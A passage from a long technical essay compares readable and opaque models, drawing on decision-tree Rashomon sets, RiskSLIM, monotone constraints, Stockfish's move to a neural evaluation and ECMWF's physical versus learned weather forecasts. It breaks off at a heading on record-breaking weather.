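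Later algorithms have made this more practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and still have the best ones. Its method was up to 100 times faster than the previous best method. Exact methods still need time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the trees, so other researchers compute approximate sets. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) uses the exact search only for the lower parts of each tree. Heile and colleagues judge each possible question by quickly completing the tree below it, and report that their method regularly finds almost the whole set. An approximate list is enough to find a tree with a wanted property, but it can't show that no such tree exists, as a complete list could.

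### Picking a tree: an invented example

In a made-up example, a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and sets λ to 0.01. It wants a tree that doesn't use postcodes, never lowers the predicted risk when missed payments rise, and approves two groups of applicants at rates no more than five percentage points apart.

| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective | Uses postcode? | Risk never falls with missed payments? | Approval gap (points) |
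|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 4 | 0.280 | yes | yes | 9 |
| B | 238 | 5 | 0.288 | no | no | 6 |
| C | 252 | 3 | 0.282 | no | yes | 12 |
| D | 251 | 4 | 0.291 | no | yes | 4 |
| E | 265 | 3 | 0.295 | no | yes | 2 |

Tree A has the lowest objective. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 1.05 × 0.280 = 0.294, which excludes E. Of the four trees in the set, only D meets all three conditions. It makes 11 more errors than A per 1,000 loans. The lender found D without changing the training algorithm or writing the conditions into an objective, and could add another condition by filtering the same list again.

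Two of the three conditions, the ban on postcodes and the rule about missed payments, concern the tree's form, so the lender can confirm that they hold for every future applicant by checking a handful of leaves. The third, the approval gap, is measured on 1,000 past loans. Among millions of trees, some will show a small gap by luck, so the lender would have to measure it again on new data.

The list can help with repairs too. Suppose the lender discovers that 1% of the records are wrong and deletes them. Xin and colleagues prove that the best tree for the remaining data is already in the original set if the tolerance is at least

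2 × (share of records deleted) / (lowest objective) = 2 × 0.01 / 0.280 ≈ 0.071

So a list with a tolerance of 7.2% would be certain to contain it, while the 5% list might not.

Small readable models make it easier to choose among equally accurate scores, but this is because the class of models is small enough to search. Someone can train a neural network fifty times from different starting points and keep the one with the best properties, but they can't find out what other accurate networks exist.

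### Proving that no better score exists

A modeller can also state the conditions in advance and ask a computer for the best scoring system that meets them. For RiskSLIM, Rudin gives the problem as

minimize: average logistic loss + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

where the logistic loss penalizes confident wrong predictions, and the points for each input are whole numbers from −10 to 10. With 20 inputs there are 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible scores. The algorithm solves the problem with integer programming, which finds the best whole-number solution by ruling out large groups of candidates together.

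The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the points, so a flat surface that touches it never rises above it. The algorithm replaces the loss with several of these surfaces, which gives an easier problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 1.4 points for an input, the algorithm splits the problem into one branch with at most 1 point and another with at least 2. If the solution has only whole numbers, the algorithm calculates the true loss there and adds another surface. It drops a branch when the branch's lower bound is worse than the value of the best score found so far. When no branches are left, that score is provably the best. If the user stops early with a best objective of 0.512 and a lower bound of 0.510, no permitted score can be better by more than 0.002.

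A lender could ban an input by fixing its points at zero, or require that missed payments never earn negative points. Solving the problem with and without such a condition shows exactly how much the condition worsens the fit to the training data. Rudin values the proof of optimality because, when an ordinary algorithm produces a poor model, its user can't tell whether the conditions were too strict or the search was bad.

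RiskSLIM can solve problems with a moderate number of inputs within minutes, however many cases there are. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by adding and removing inputs and rounding the results. RiskSLIM's proof that a score is optimal covers only the training data, the inputs supplied and the permitted point values. It doesn't show that the score will work next year, or that no neural network could do better.

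### Monotone black boxes

The credit model's guarantee comes from its non-negative weights and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Such weights work just as well in the never-falling networks described at the beginning. Chen and colleagues note that their model has essentially the same form as a two-layer neural network with most of the connections removed.

Other opaque models can have the same property. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, often hundreds, and has an option to make the result monotone, so that, for example, predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. With this option on, XGBoost rejects any split on missed payments that would give people with more of them a lower risk. It then limits the values on each side of the split so that later splits can't reverse the order. The risk value from each tree therefore can't fall as missed payments rise, and neither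 can the sum. This holds for every possible applicant, although nobody could read hundreds of trees and say what each is for.

Lattice networks, which Rudin's article cites as an example of building in monotonicity, are made of lookup tables. A table with ten inputs, each with two levels, stores 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, and the model interpolates between them. To ensure that the output never falls as one input rises, the training algorithm keeps each of the 512 values at that input's high level at least as large as the matching value at its low level. Adding such tables together or feeding one into another preserves this property, but a network of many overlapping tables is unreadable.

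Rudin might not call these models fully opaque, because she places models whose output must rise with an input at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum of interpretability. But if any such constraint makes a model interpretable, the claim that interpretable models are easier to give chosen properties becomes true almost by definition. A sum of 500 monotone trees has a useful property, but a person still can't trace a wrong prediction to one part and fix it there.

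Some networks called "monotone" don't guarantee a lender that predicted risk will never fall as missed payments rise. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) keeps the weights positive only from a chosen hidden layer onwards. The output is therefore monotone in the values that this layer computes, but the earlier layers can combine the inputs in any way, so the output need not be monotone in the inputs themselves.

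Requiring monotonicity seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the expected direction is right, because the requirement then mostly rules out patterns caused by noise. In the credit comparison, the single-layer additive model was 73.6% accurate with the requirement, and logistic regression on the same binned inputs was 73.1% accurate without it. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a monotone version of XGBoost or of a neural network on the credit data. Their results therefore show that a readable model can meet FICO's requirement without losing accuracy, but not that it does so better than an opaque model with the same requirement.

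### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate and that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss their main benefit. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. At the end, the most accurate models were simple. This directly supports the view that readable models are easier to refine, though no second team tried to improve an opaque model over the same period.

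Other results show that readable models can be less accurate, and that the loss depends heavily on which one is chosen. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested their network against RiskSLIM and an ordinary decision tree on five datasets. In predicting whether adults earned more than $50,000, the network was 84.3% accurate, the tree 82.2% and RiskSLIM 75.3%. On a dataset of poisonous mushrooms, RiskSLIM was 100% accurate and the network 96.0%. Arya and colleagues describe a chip manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree. The tree performed about 13% better after IBM's researchers used an accurate neural network to weight the training cases. In the earthquake study described earlier, XGBoost outperformed the additive model even before the researchers edited the additive model.

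In 2025, Arslan and colleagues wrote only that the trade-off may be negligible "in some applications". In January of that year, Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a black-box neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. They reported that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, which is about the size of the credit dataset. The credit and recidivism comparisons predate this version, so the interpretable models that tied with black boxes in them may be less accurate than TabPFN. However, TabPFN's weights are fixed before a lender uses it, so the lender can't make it monotone just by training it on the lender's own data with non-negative weights.

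The argument that a simple model is probably among the best is much weaker for images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and Rudin agrees that a rule using only a few pixels makes no sense. There may be a huge number of accurate image models, but each has to detect edges and shapes in the pixels before it can recognize anything. Text has a similar problem, since the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. In the recidivism data, many different rules can do equally well because even the best models get about a third of cases wrong. But people mostly agree on what a photograph shows, so an image model has to be right nearly every time to count as accurate, and few simple models are.

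## Replacing hand-written chess evaluation with a neural network

The credit and recidivism comparisons show how accurate finished models are, but not how quickly people can improve them. Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, allows a more direct measurement. In 2020 its developers replaced its readable model with an opaque one, and they judged changes to both by the same kind of test.

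A chess program, or engine, has two main parts. The *search* works through possible moves and replies. The *evaluation function* assigns a number to each position where the search stops, measuring how good the position is for one side. The engine then plays the move that leads to the best position it can force.

### The hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's old evaluation added up terms that experts had written for chess concepts. Some counted material (the pieces each side has left), and others scored pawn structure or king safety. The Chessprogramming wiki also lists a *tapered evaluation*, which keeps separate scores for the middlegame and the endgame and blends them:

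score = p × (middlegame score) + (1 − p) × (endgame score)

Here p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If the penalty for an exposed king is 0.6 pawns in the middlegame and 0.1 in the endgame (invented values), it is 0.35 when p is 0.5.

A weaker engine called Facón had a fault in exactly this part. According to *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), the program calculated the phase of the game the wrong way round, which had switched off king safety in the middlegame since version 1.1. Fixing this in version 1.5 gained 224 Elo points in games against the unrepaired program. Elo ratings turn results into a scale of strength. With a lead of d points, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

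1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which gives 64% for 100 points and 78% for 224. Facón's fault had one location and a simple repair, as premise 2 would predict, but it went unnoticed for several versions in code that a person had written.

A developer can know what a term is for without knowing how much it should count, so Stockfish's developers tuned the weights by automated play. In the usual method, a program shifts many weights at random, plays this version against one with the opposite shifts, and moves the weights slightly towards the winner's values.

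### How a change gets in

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish. Volunteers' computers then play the changed version against the current one through a system called Fishtest. The Stockfish team reported peaks of 25,600 games a minute in its announcement of version 11.

Many useful changes are worth only an Elo point or two, so a fixed number of games would be too few for some and wasteful for others. Fishtest uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which keeps recalculating

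ln( probability of the results if the change gains 2 Elo / probability if it gains nothing )

The test accepts the change when this number reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. At either threshold, the results are about 19 times as probable under one assumption as under the other, which keeps the risk of each kind of wrong decision near 5%.

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025) records a small change to the search that passed its first test after 62,496 short games, with 16,197 wins and 15,844 losses. It then needed 400,470 longer games to pass a second test with slightly stricter limits. Those longer games correspond to an advantage of about 0.9 Elo. A third test, with 125,394 still longer games, checked that the change did no harm at that length.

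Readable terms have a limited role in this way of working. A programmer can look at the king safety term and think of an improvement, but must test it in games to find out whether it helps. The same method can test changes to a model that nobody can read.

### A network that is cheap to update

The replacement is an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, which programmers first developed for shogi (Japanese chess). Its inputs are simple facts, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4", listed once from each side's point of view. For each side, the first layer holds 256 running sums, and every true fact adds one weight to each sum. There are 41,024 possible facts, so the layer has about 10.5 million weights, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A few much smaller layers turn the sums into a score.

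An engine evaluates enormous numbers of positions, so a network this large would normally be too slow on an ordinary processor. But most moves change very few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous sums instead of recalculating them. At the start of a game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so calculating one side's sums from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. If a knight moves, the engine subtracts 256 weights for its old square and adds 256 for its new one, a total of 512 operations. Only a king move requires a full recalculation for that side.

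According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. For the first round of training, those searches used the hand-written evaluation. The network could still become more accurate than that evaluation, because the scores took into account positions several moves ahead and the network learned to estimate them without searching.

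Later the developers trained on more and better data. For version 14 they combined billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated with billions from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The Stockfish team reported that they could train a good network in a couple of hours. In August 2024, as NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859* (2024) records, they also tuned parameters of the network itself with the old method, which doesn't require anyone to know what a parameter is for.

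### Playing strength before and after

The cleanest comparison comes from August 2020, when the developers made the switch and could run the same engine with either evaluation. In 60,000 short games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, for a score of 63.0%, or a lead of 92.8 Elo. With more time and eight processor threads per engine, the lead was 89.5 Elo over 40,000 games. The team had put the total gain from each of the previous three releases, including improvements to the search, at 45 to 50 Elo.

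The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions on the same scale, at three speeds of play. The figures below are calculated from its ratings and release dates.

| Versions | Period | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11, hand-written | Feb 2018 – Jan 2020 | 38 a year | 48 a year | 22 a year |
| 11 to 12, the switch | Jan – Sep 2020 | 168 in total | 105 in total | 90 in total |
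| 12 to 15, network | Sep 2020 – Apr 2022 | 83 a year | 72 a year | 42 a year |
| 15 to 18, network | Apr 2022 – Jan 2026 | 24 a year | 6 a year | 17 a year |

For a year and a half after the switch, progress was about twice as fast as it had been with the hand-written evaluation, but then it became slower than before the switch. One likely reason is that top engines now draw so many games that extra strength earns few extra points. The project's own tests show larger gains than the index does. For example, they show a gain of up to 46 Elo for version 18 over version 17, while the index shows between 10 and 31. The rates of progress also include work on the search, so they don't measure the evaluation alone.

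The size of the 2020 jump depends on which rating list is used. Rebel13.nl (2021) compares two independent lists and finds that the best engine gained 125 points that year on one but only 38 on the other, which looks like an ordinary year's gain.

### Removing the old terms

The engine used both evaluations for three years. On the day the network was added, the developers restricted it to positions with roughly balanced material, because the hand-written evaluation was faster to calculate. By 2023 the engine used the hand-written evaluation only for positions nearly decided by a large material advantage, where speed mattered more than accuracy.

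NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for deleting Stockfish's hand-written evaluation in July 2023. It made up roughly a quarter of the code and had not led to the hoped-for new inputs for the network or ideas for the search. Removing it lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each, which the developers accepted in return for a simpler program. The project's documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* quotes, gives the gap between the old evaluation and the network as about 250 Elo in the network's favor. The gap had been about 90 Elo when Stockfish switched to the network, but since then nobody had worked on the old terms, and the developers had been tuning the rest of the engine to suit the network.

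Chess concepts later returned as inputs to the network. Version 18, released in January 2026, added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and the Stockfish team credits them with more accurate evaluations. Version 19 followed in September with inputs for pairs of pawns, and the team reports a total gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. People used their understanding of chess to choose these inputs, and training set the weights.

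Named inputs also made one repair easy to specify. In February 2026 a developer removed the inputs for threats against kings, which saved 13 MB. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that the new network passed tests of 33,664 and 46,896 games designed to catch a loss of strength. So an opaque network can have parts that a person can name and remove, although here the developers also replaced the trained network. They could judge the effect on its remaining weights only by playing games.

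### Contempt as a chosen property

Some users want an engine to do more than play the objectively best move. A strong player facing a weaker one may prefer a complicated position to an easy draw. An engine's *contempt* setting can produce this behaviour by adding a small bonus to its own side's score, so that a level position looks slightly favourable and a draw looks worse than playing on.

The Stockfish team switched contempt on by default in version 9, when the evaluation was still hand-written. It worked as intended in games but distorted analysis. One user complained in *Stockfish 10 beta* (2018) that the evaluation could show both sides ahead at once when the engine played itself. Even though the evaluation's terms were readable, it was not easy to control this property cleanly. The standard program let users turn off only part of the effect of contempt, so this user modified the code.

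Current versions of Stockfish have no contempt setting, though a programmer could still create one by adding a bonus to the network's output. Stockfish still has a setting that weakens it to a chosen Elo rating, which the team calibrated for version 16. But users lost control over individual concepts such as king safety, which nobody can switch off on its own in the network. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user pointed out that the old terms could be switched on or off to suit a player's level.

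Leela's developers built a contempt setting for a network that had never had readable terms. Since 2019 Leela's network has given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives an example with 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which is an expected score of

0.395 + 0.324 / 2 = 0.557

Leela Chess Zero's developers first let users change the value of a draw. If a draw counts as a loss, the expected score in the example drops to 0.395. But the project's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that changing the value had little effect on which openings Leela chose.

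Version 0.30 adjusts the three probabilities themselves, according to the strength of the players and the difference between them. Suppose the network gives a quiet line a 10% chance of a win, 80% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and a sharp line 40%, 20% and 40%. Against an equal opponent, both are worth 0.5. Against a weaker one, the adjusted figures might be 11%, 80% and 9% for the quiet line and 52%, 19% and 29% for the sharp one. The quiet line is now worth 0.51 and the sharp line 0.615, so Leela prefers the sharp line. (These numbers are invented.)

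The developers could do this without knowing what any weight in the network does, because the outputs have a known meaning. But users have to look up how often their network expects a draw from the starting position, which is about 58% for recent networks. The part of the network that suggests moves stays the same, so the search has to examine at least 10,000 positions before the setting works as intended. Leela still played reasonably well when it was missing a rook and a knight, but it played poorly when it was missing certain bishops.

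### The bitter lesson

Seventeen months before Stockfish's switch, Sutton (2019) made the rival claim about data and computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep growing with computing power. His examples include the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

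The roboticist Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that people were still supplying ingenuity, only in different parts of the work. People designed image networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. They also choose the network's structure and training procedure, and they put knowledge into the labels of the training data. Brooks added that these networks need far more examples than a person does, that chips were improving more slowly, and that the money and energy required were shutting out universities. He wanted to count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

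Sutton accepts some built-in structure in vision networks, such as convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so the disagreement is partly about how much structure is worth building in.

Stockfish supports parts of both arguments. A learned evaluation beat one that experts had refined for over a decade, as Sutton would expect. However, the hand-written version was still gaining about 50 Elo per release, and in October 2019 it won a championship final against a version of Leela. The network that replaced it also fits Brooks's description, because people designed its inputs and its method of updating to suit ordinary processors, and later added threats and pawn pairs to the inputs. His concern about resources applies less to running the network than to producing its training data, which for version 19 meant hundreds of billions of positions that Leela had rescored.

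DeLong (2025) asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* which problems the lesson holds for. Chess is an unusually favourable one because its rules are fully known, so engines can generate as many new positions as their owners' computers can handle. Skala also improved with more data, but its developers needed a demanding calculation to get each accurate energy. More computing could not have supplied the records missing from the pneumonia data.

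Chess also has an exact measure of success. If a change wins more games, the engine is stronger, and the developers don't need to know why. A hospital choosing a pneumonia model has no such test. Even in chess, the measure is an average over many games, so it can miss weaknesses in particular positions. In 2024, Stockfish's developers added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. It passed their tests but underperformed in some positions until they retired it in version 19.

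## Physical and learned weather models

Weather models, like chess programs, can be tested regularly, because forecasters can compare every forecast with the actual weather within days. Also as in chess, people have spent decades improving readable models, here physical ones, and opaque learned models overtook them on most scores within a few years. Unlike in chess, nobody can produce extra data to train on, and users need forecasts to be right about rare events as well as on average.

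The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), alongside a learned one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

### How a physical model makes a forecast

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It uses equations of motion, which apply Newton's laws and the conservation of mass and energy to a moving gas, to calculate these values a few minutes later. It repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast. One term in the equations describes how wind carries cold air into a cell:

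cooling = wind speed × (temperature difference / distance) × time

If the wind blows at 10 metres per second from a place 10 km away that is 2°C colder, this term cools the cell in ten minutes by

10 × (2 / 10,000) × 600 = 1.2°C

Most clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so the model needs a simplified formula, called a *parameterization*, for their average effect. One classic formula gives the share of a cell that clouds cover:

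cover = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))

Here h is the relative humidity of the cell, and h₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds form. When h is 0.9, an h₀ of 0.8 gives 29% cloud cover, and an h₀ of 0.7 gives 42%. The effect of h₀ is easy to see, but no single measurement gives its value, because it stands for many different clouds.

Named coefficients make some repairs easy to specify. In slides on ECMWF's temperature forecasts, Haiden (2026) describes retuning a coefficient that controls evaporation, the minimum resistance of tall vegetation to losing water through its leaves. The change improved the ensemble forecasts by about 10%, and ECMWF plans to include it in a later version of the IFS. Haiden also attributes the German weather service's lead in temperature forecasts to a method that keeps adjusting such coefficients automatically.

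### Errors that cancel

Physical models have many uncertain coefficients, and modellers can't set each one separately. *The art and science of climate model tuning* describes how climate modellers adjust them until the model as a whole agrees with chosen observations. So a physical climate model is partly fitted to observations, even though people can read its individual parts.

Modellers often tune cloud coefficients until the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere matches satellite measurements. This can give the right total with the wrong clouds. For example, many climate models have simulated too few low clouds and made them too bright. Suppose clouds really cover 60% of the sky and reflect 50% of the sunlight that hits them, while a tuned model has 50% cover and 60% reflection (invented values):

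real: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
model: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

A researcher now corrects the cover to 60% without changing the brightness. The model's clouds then reflect 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the sunlight. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre on average, so the corrected model reflects about 20 watts per square metre too much, and its climate becomes too cold. Correcting one part has made the model as a whole worse. Errors in fitted density functionals cancelled in much the same way.

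Saravanan (2021) compares this with the Leaning Tower of Pisa, where repairs over the centuries often had unexpected effects that further repairs had to compensate for. Such compensation weakens premise 3, because a modeller can edit the cloud formula separately but may then have to retune several others. It also makes faults harder to locate, because two wrong parts can still produce a correct total.

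### Learning from reanalysis

Learned models replace the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. Observations are too sparse to fill a global grid, so ECMWF combines them with a short forecast from its physical model, the IFS, a procedure called *data assimilation*. The resulting estimate of the whole atmosphere is called an *analysis*. To make a *reanalysis*, ECMWF repeats this procedure for past decades with one fixed version of the model. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced with an older version of the IFS.

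GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was one of the first learned models to rival the IFS. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes it as a graph neural network. Such a network represents places on the globe as linked points and repeatedly passes information along the links. AIFS has a similar design and also uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS*, 2024).

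Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how they trained the 2025 version:

1. The network received the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicted the state six hours later. Training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared error, using ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022.
2. The network then received its own predictions as inputs and learned to forecast up to 72 hours ahead in steps of six hours. This stage used ECMWF's daily analyses for 2016 to 2022, which resemble the data it would start from in use.

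Training AIFS took about three days on a supercomputer. The trained network produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Nobody can identify the weights that represent evaporation from trees, so the repair Haiden describes has no direct equivalent in AIFS.

### Official scores and operational use

In November 2024, ECMWF introduced version 49r1 of the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that it improved forecasts for the next several days by several percent outside the tropics. The ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, had its largest gain in upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. Large errors in temperature and wind near the ground became about 10% less frequent, but rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1%.

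AIFS became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. According to Haiden and Chevallier, both versions typically had errors 5–15% lower than those of the IFS for most quantities. Rain forecasts were about 10% better, giving half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also located tropical cyclones more accurately, but it underestimated their strength, so its strength errors were generally larger.

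The switch to a learned model therefore gained more than the best physical upgrade in over a decade. But that gain also depended on work on the physical model, because the IFS produced the learned model's training data and produces the analysis that starts each of its forecasts. In Jacobs's *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, an official at the US weather agency NOAA similarly attributes much of the gain in skill of the agency's own learned models to training on analyses.

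It is less clear that learned models keep improving faster. ECMWF's advisory committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. ECMWF introduced AIFS version 2 in May 2026, together with version 50r1 of the IFS. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the single forecast gained three days of skill in parts of the stratosphere and that its errors in wave height were about 10% lower than those of the new IFS. However, it was slightly worse than its predecessor on several standard scores, for reasons explained below. These results come from one upgrade, which is not enough to establish a trend.

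Weather services are adding learned models to their physical ones. For a 16-day forecast, NOAA's learned model uses 0.3% of the computing resources that its physical model needs, but the agency told reporters that it doesn't intend to replace the physical models. It also runs a hybrid ensemble that combines both kinds. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a joint project with 17 national weather services, and notes that current operational systems still depend on conventional data assimilation. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that ECMWF has begun running in real time, which forecasts directly from observations without the analysis that data assimilation produces.

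### A better physical model and worse learned forecasts

AIFS's dependence on the IFS caused a problem in 2026, when IFS version 50r1 improved the treatment of snow on sea ice and the exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere. When ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new analyses, its errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%, because the network had learned patterns in the old analyses that the improvements removed. AIFS therefore needed retraining after the IFS changed, much as a tuned climate model needs retuning after a change.

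Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, tried two repairs with five months of data from prototypes of the new IFS. One added a final round of training on the new data alone, but the network either overfitted or failed to learn the new behaviour properly, depending on how strongly each example changed the weights. The other mixed the new data with older analyses. It worked better, and ECMWF used it for version 2.

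It removed most of the loss. When Chantry and colleagues compared each forecast with its own kind of analysis, version 2's temperature errors in the Arctic were up to 30% larger than version 1's had been with the old analyses. Compared with actual observations, the new AIFS ensemble was still generally better there than the new IFS. The prototype data covered mid-May to September and December, so they contained little winter sea ice, and the team expects more data to help. This repair, which is the one defenders of black boxes propose, needed no knowledge of individual weights, but the developers had to wait for the right examples.

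### Impossible rain

Before AIFS became operational, ECMWF's test version often predicted negative rain. It also sometimes predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air, as in showers) than total rain, which is impossible. For the operational version, Moldovan and colleagues considered penalizing such outputs during training but instead built the limits into the network's last layer, so that they hold whatever the weights are. Negative values for total rain are replaced with zero. For convective rain, the network predicts a number, which the last layer limits to between 0 and 1, and the result is multiplied by total rain. If total rain is 4 mm and the raw number is 1.3, the layer cuts it to 1 and the forecast is 4 mm of convective rain.

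Setting negative rain to zero after the forecast also removes the impossible values, and ECMWF had done this with the test version. Building the limit in before training meant that the network no longer had to produce exactly zero on a dry day, because any negative number counted as no rain. Moldovan and colleagues report that rain forecasts improved substantially and that much of the excess drizzle disappeared. They did not try to make AIFS conserve mass or energy.

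### Conserving mass and energy

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added this to FuXi, a learned model trained on ERA5. They trained one version as usual and another with corrections after its output layer, both on a coarser grid than the original. At each six-hour step, the corrections

- change humidity so that the total mass of dry air stays constant,
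- change rain so that the water budget balances, and
- change temperature so that the energy budget balances.

Suppose that over six hours 100 units of water evaporate and the water held in the air decreases by 2 units. Then 102 units must have fallen as rain. If the network predicts 107, the second correction multiplies the rain in every cell by 102/107, or about 0.953.

The corrections reduced the imbalance in dry air by 80–95%. The energy imbalance fell from the order of 10¹⁶ watts to 10⁹ watts, and what remained came from the limited precision of the arithmetic. Rain forecasts improved too. At one and two days ahead, the uncorrected version scored about 20% worse than the IFS. The corrected version scored only slightly worse than the IFS up to day three, and 5–7% better after that. It also had smaller errors in temperature and pressure from about day four. The corrections lengthened each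 pass through the data in the main stage of training from about 50 to 60 minutes.

This property holds by construction, and adding it didn't require understanding FuXi's weights. But it covers only global totals. Multiplying rain everywhere by 0.953 balances the budget even if the excess fell in only one place, so the method doesn't guarantee that each region gains and loses the right amount. Even without the correction, the model's imbalances stayed at roughly the level of those in ERA5, which doesn't strictly conserve mass and energy either.

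### Blurred forecasts

Training on squared error rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to one and leaving 10 in the other. A forecast that picks a town is right half the time. When it is wrong, it is off by 20 in both towns, so its average squared error is

½ × 0² + ½ × 20² = 200

A forecast of 20 for both towns is always off by 10, so its squared error is 100. It gets the better score even though it doesn't predict a storm.

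One remedy is to train the network to produce an ensemble and score the whole set of forecasts. A common measure is the *continuous ranked probability score*:

score = (average distance of the members from the observation) − ½ × (average distance between members)

A lower score is better. Suppose one ensemble member forecasts 10 for a town, another forecasts 30, and either value could occur. Whichever does, the members' average distance from the outcome is 10. The average distance between members is also 10, counting each member's zero distance from itself. The score subtracts half the second average from the first, giving 10 − 5 = 5. Two blurred members that both forecast 20 would score 10. This objective therefore rewards sharp members that disagree when the weather is uncertain. For the second version of its ensemble, ECMWF also adopted an objective that scores the forecast on several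 spatial scales, which Clare and colleagues say helped to reduce artefacts.

A sharper single forecast can be less accurate by the usual measures. Chantry and colleagues report that the single forecast of AIFS version 2 is less smooth than the previous version's and has slightly larger squared errors, but they still consider it more useful. The new version also reproduces the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, much better than its predecessor. Clare and colleagues note that this improvement didn't lead directly to better scores. A developer who accepted only changes that improved the score, as Stockfish's developers largely do, might have rejected this one.

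Learned ensembles avoid this trade-off better, but their winds can look realistic without behaving realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares four of them with the IFS ensemble. AIFS, GenCast (from Google DeepMind) and FourCastNet 3 had about the right amount of wind energy at each scale but didn't reproduce the expected flow of energy from small scales to large ones.

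The fourth ensemble, NeuralGCM, did reproduce this flow. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a hybrid in which a conventional solver handles the large-scale equations of motion and a neural network replaces the parameterizations. The network was trained through the solver, so it learned corrections that work with the equations. But NeuralGCM had too little wind energy at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which the 2026 comparison traces to the stage where the ensemble adds random noise.

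### Small disturbances

In physical models, a tiny disturbance to the starting conditions grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads to larger ones. This is the *butterfly effect*, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Researchers test for it by running a model twice from almost identical states and measuring how fast the winds diverge. All four learned ensembles in the comparison reproduced the spread to larger scales, but they reproduced the rapid early growth poorly, even NeuralGCM, which has a physical core.

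*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) offers an explanation based on the length of the time step. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, has separate networks that step forward by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. Its developers combined them to keep the number of steps small, because each step can add an error. A five-day forecast takes 5 steps with the 24-hour network but 120 with the one-hour network. When the one-hour network ran continuously in the paper's experiments, small disturbances grew rapidly, almost as they do in a physical model, but the forecasts became less accurate.

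So the tested remedy reduces accuracy, and it is uncertain how much of the butterfly effect a good forecast needs. According to the same study, the usual picture of the effect comes largely from physical models, which also have faults. A learned model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about the atmosphere.

### Record-breaking weather

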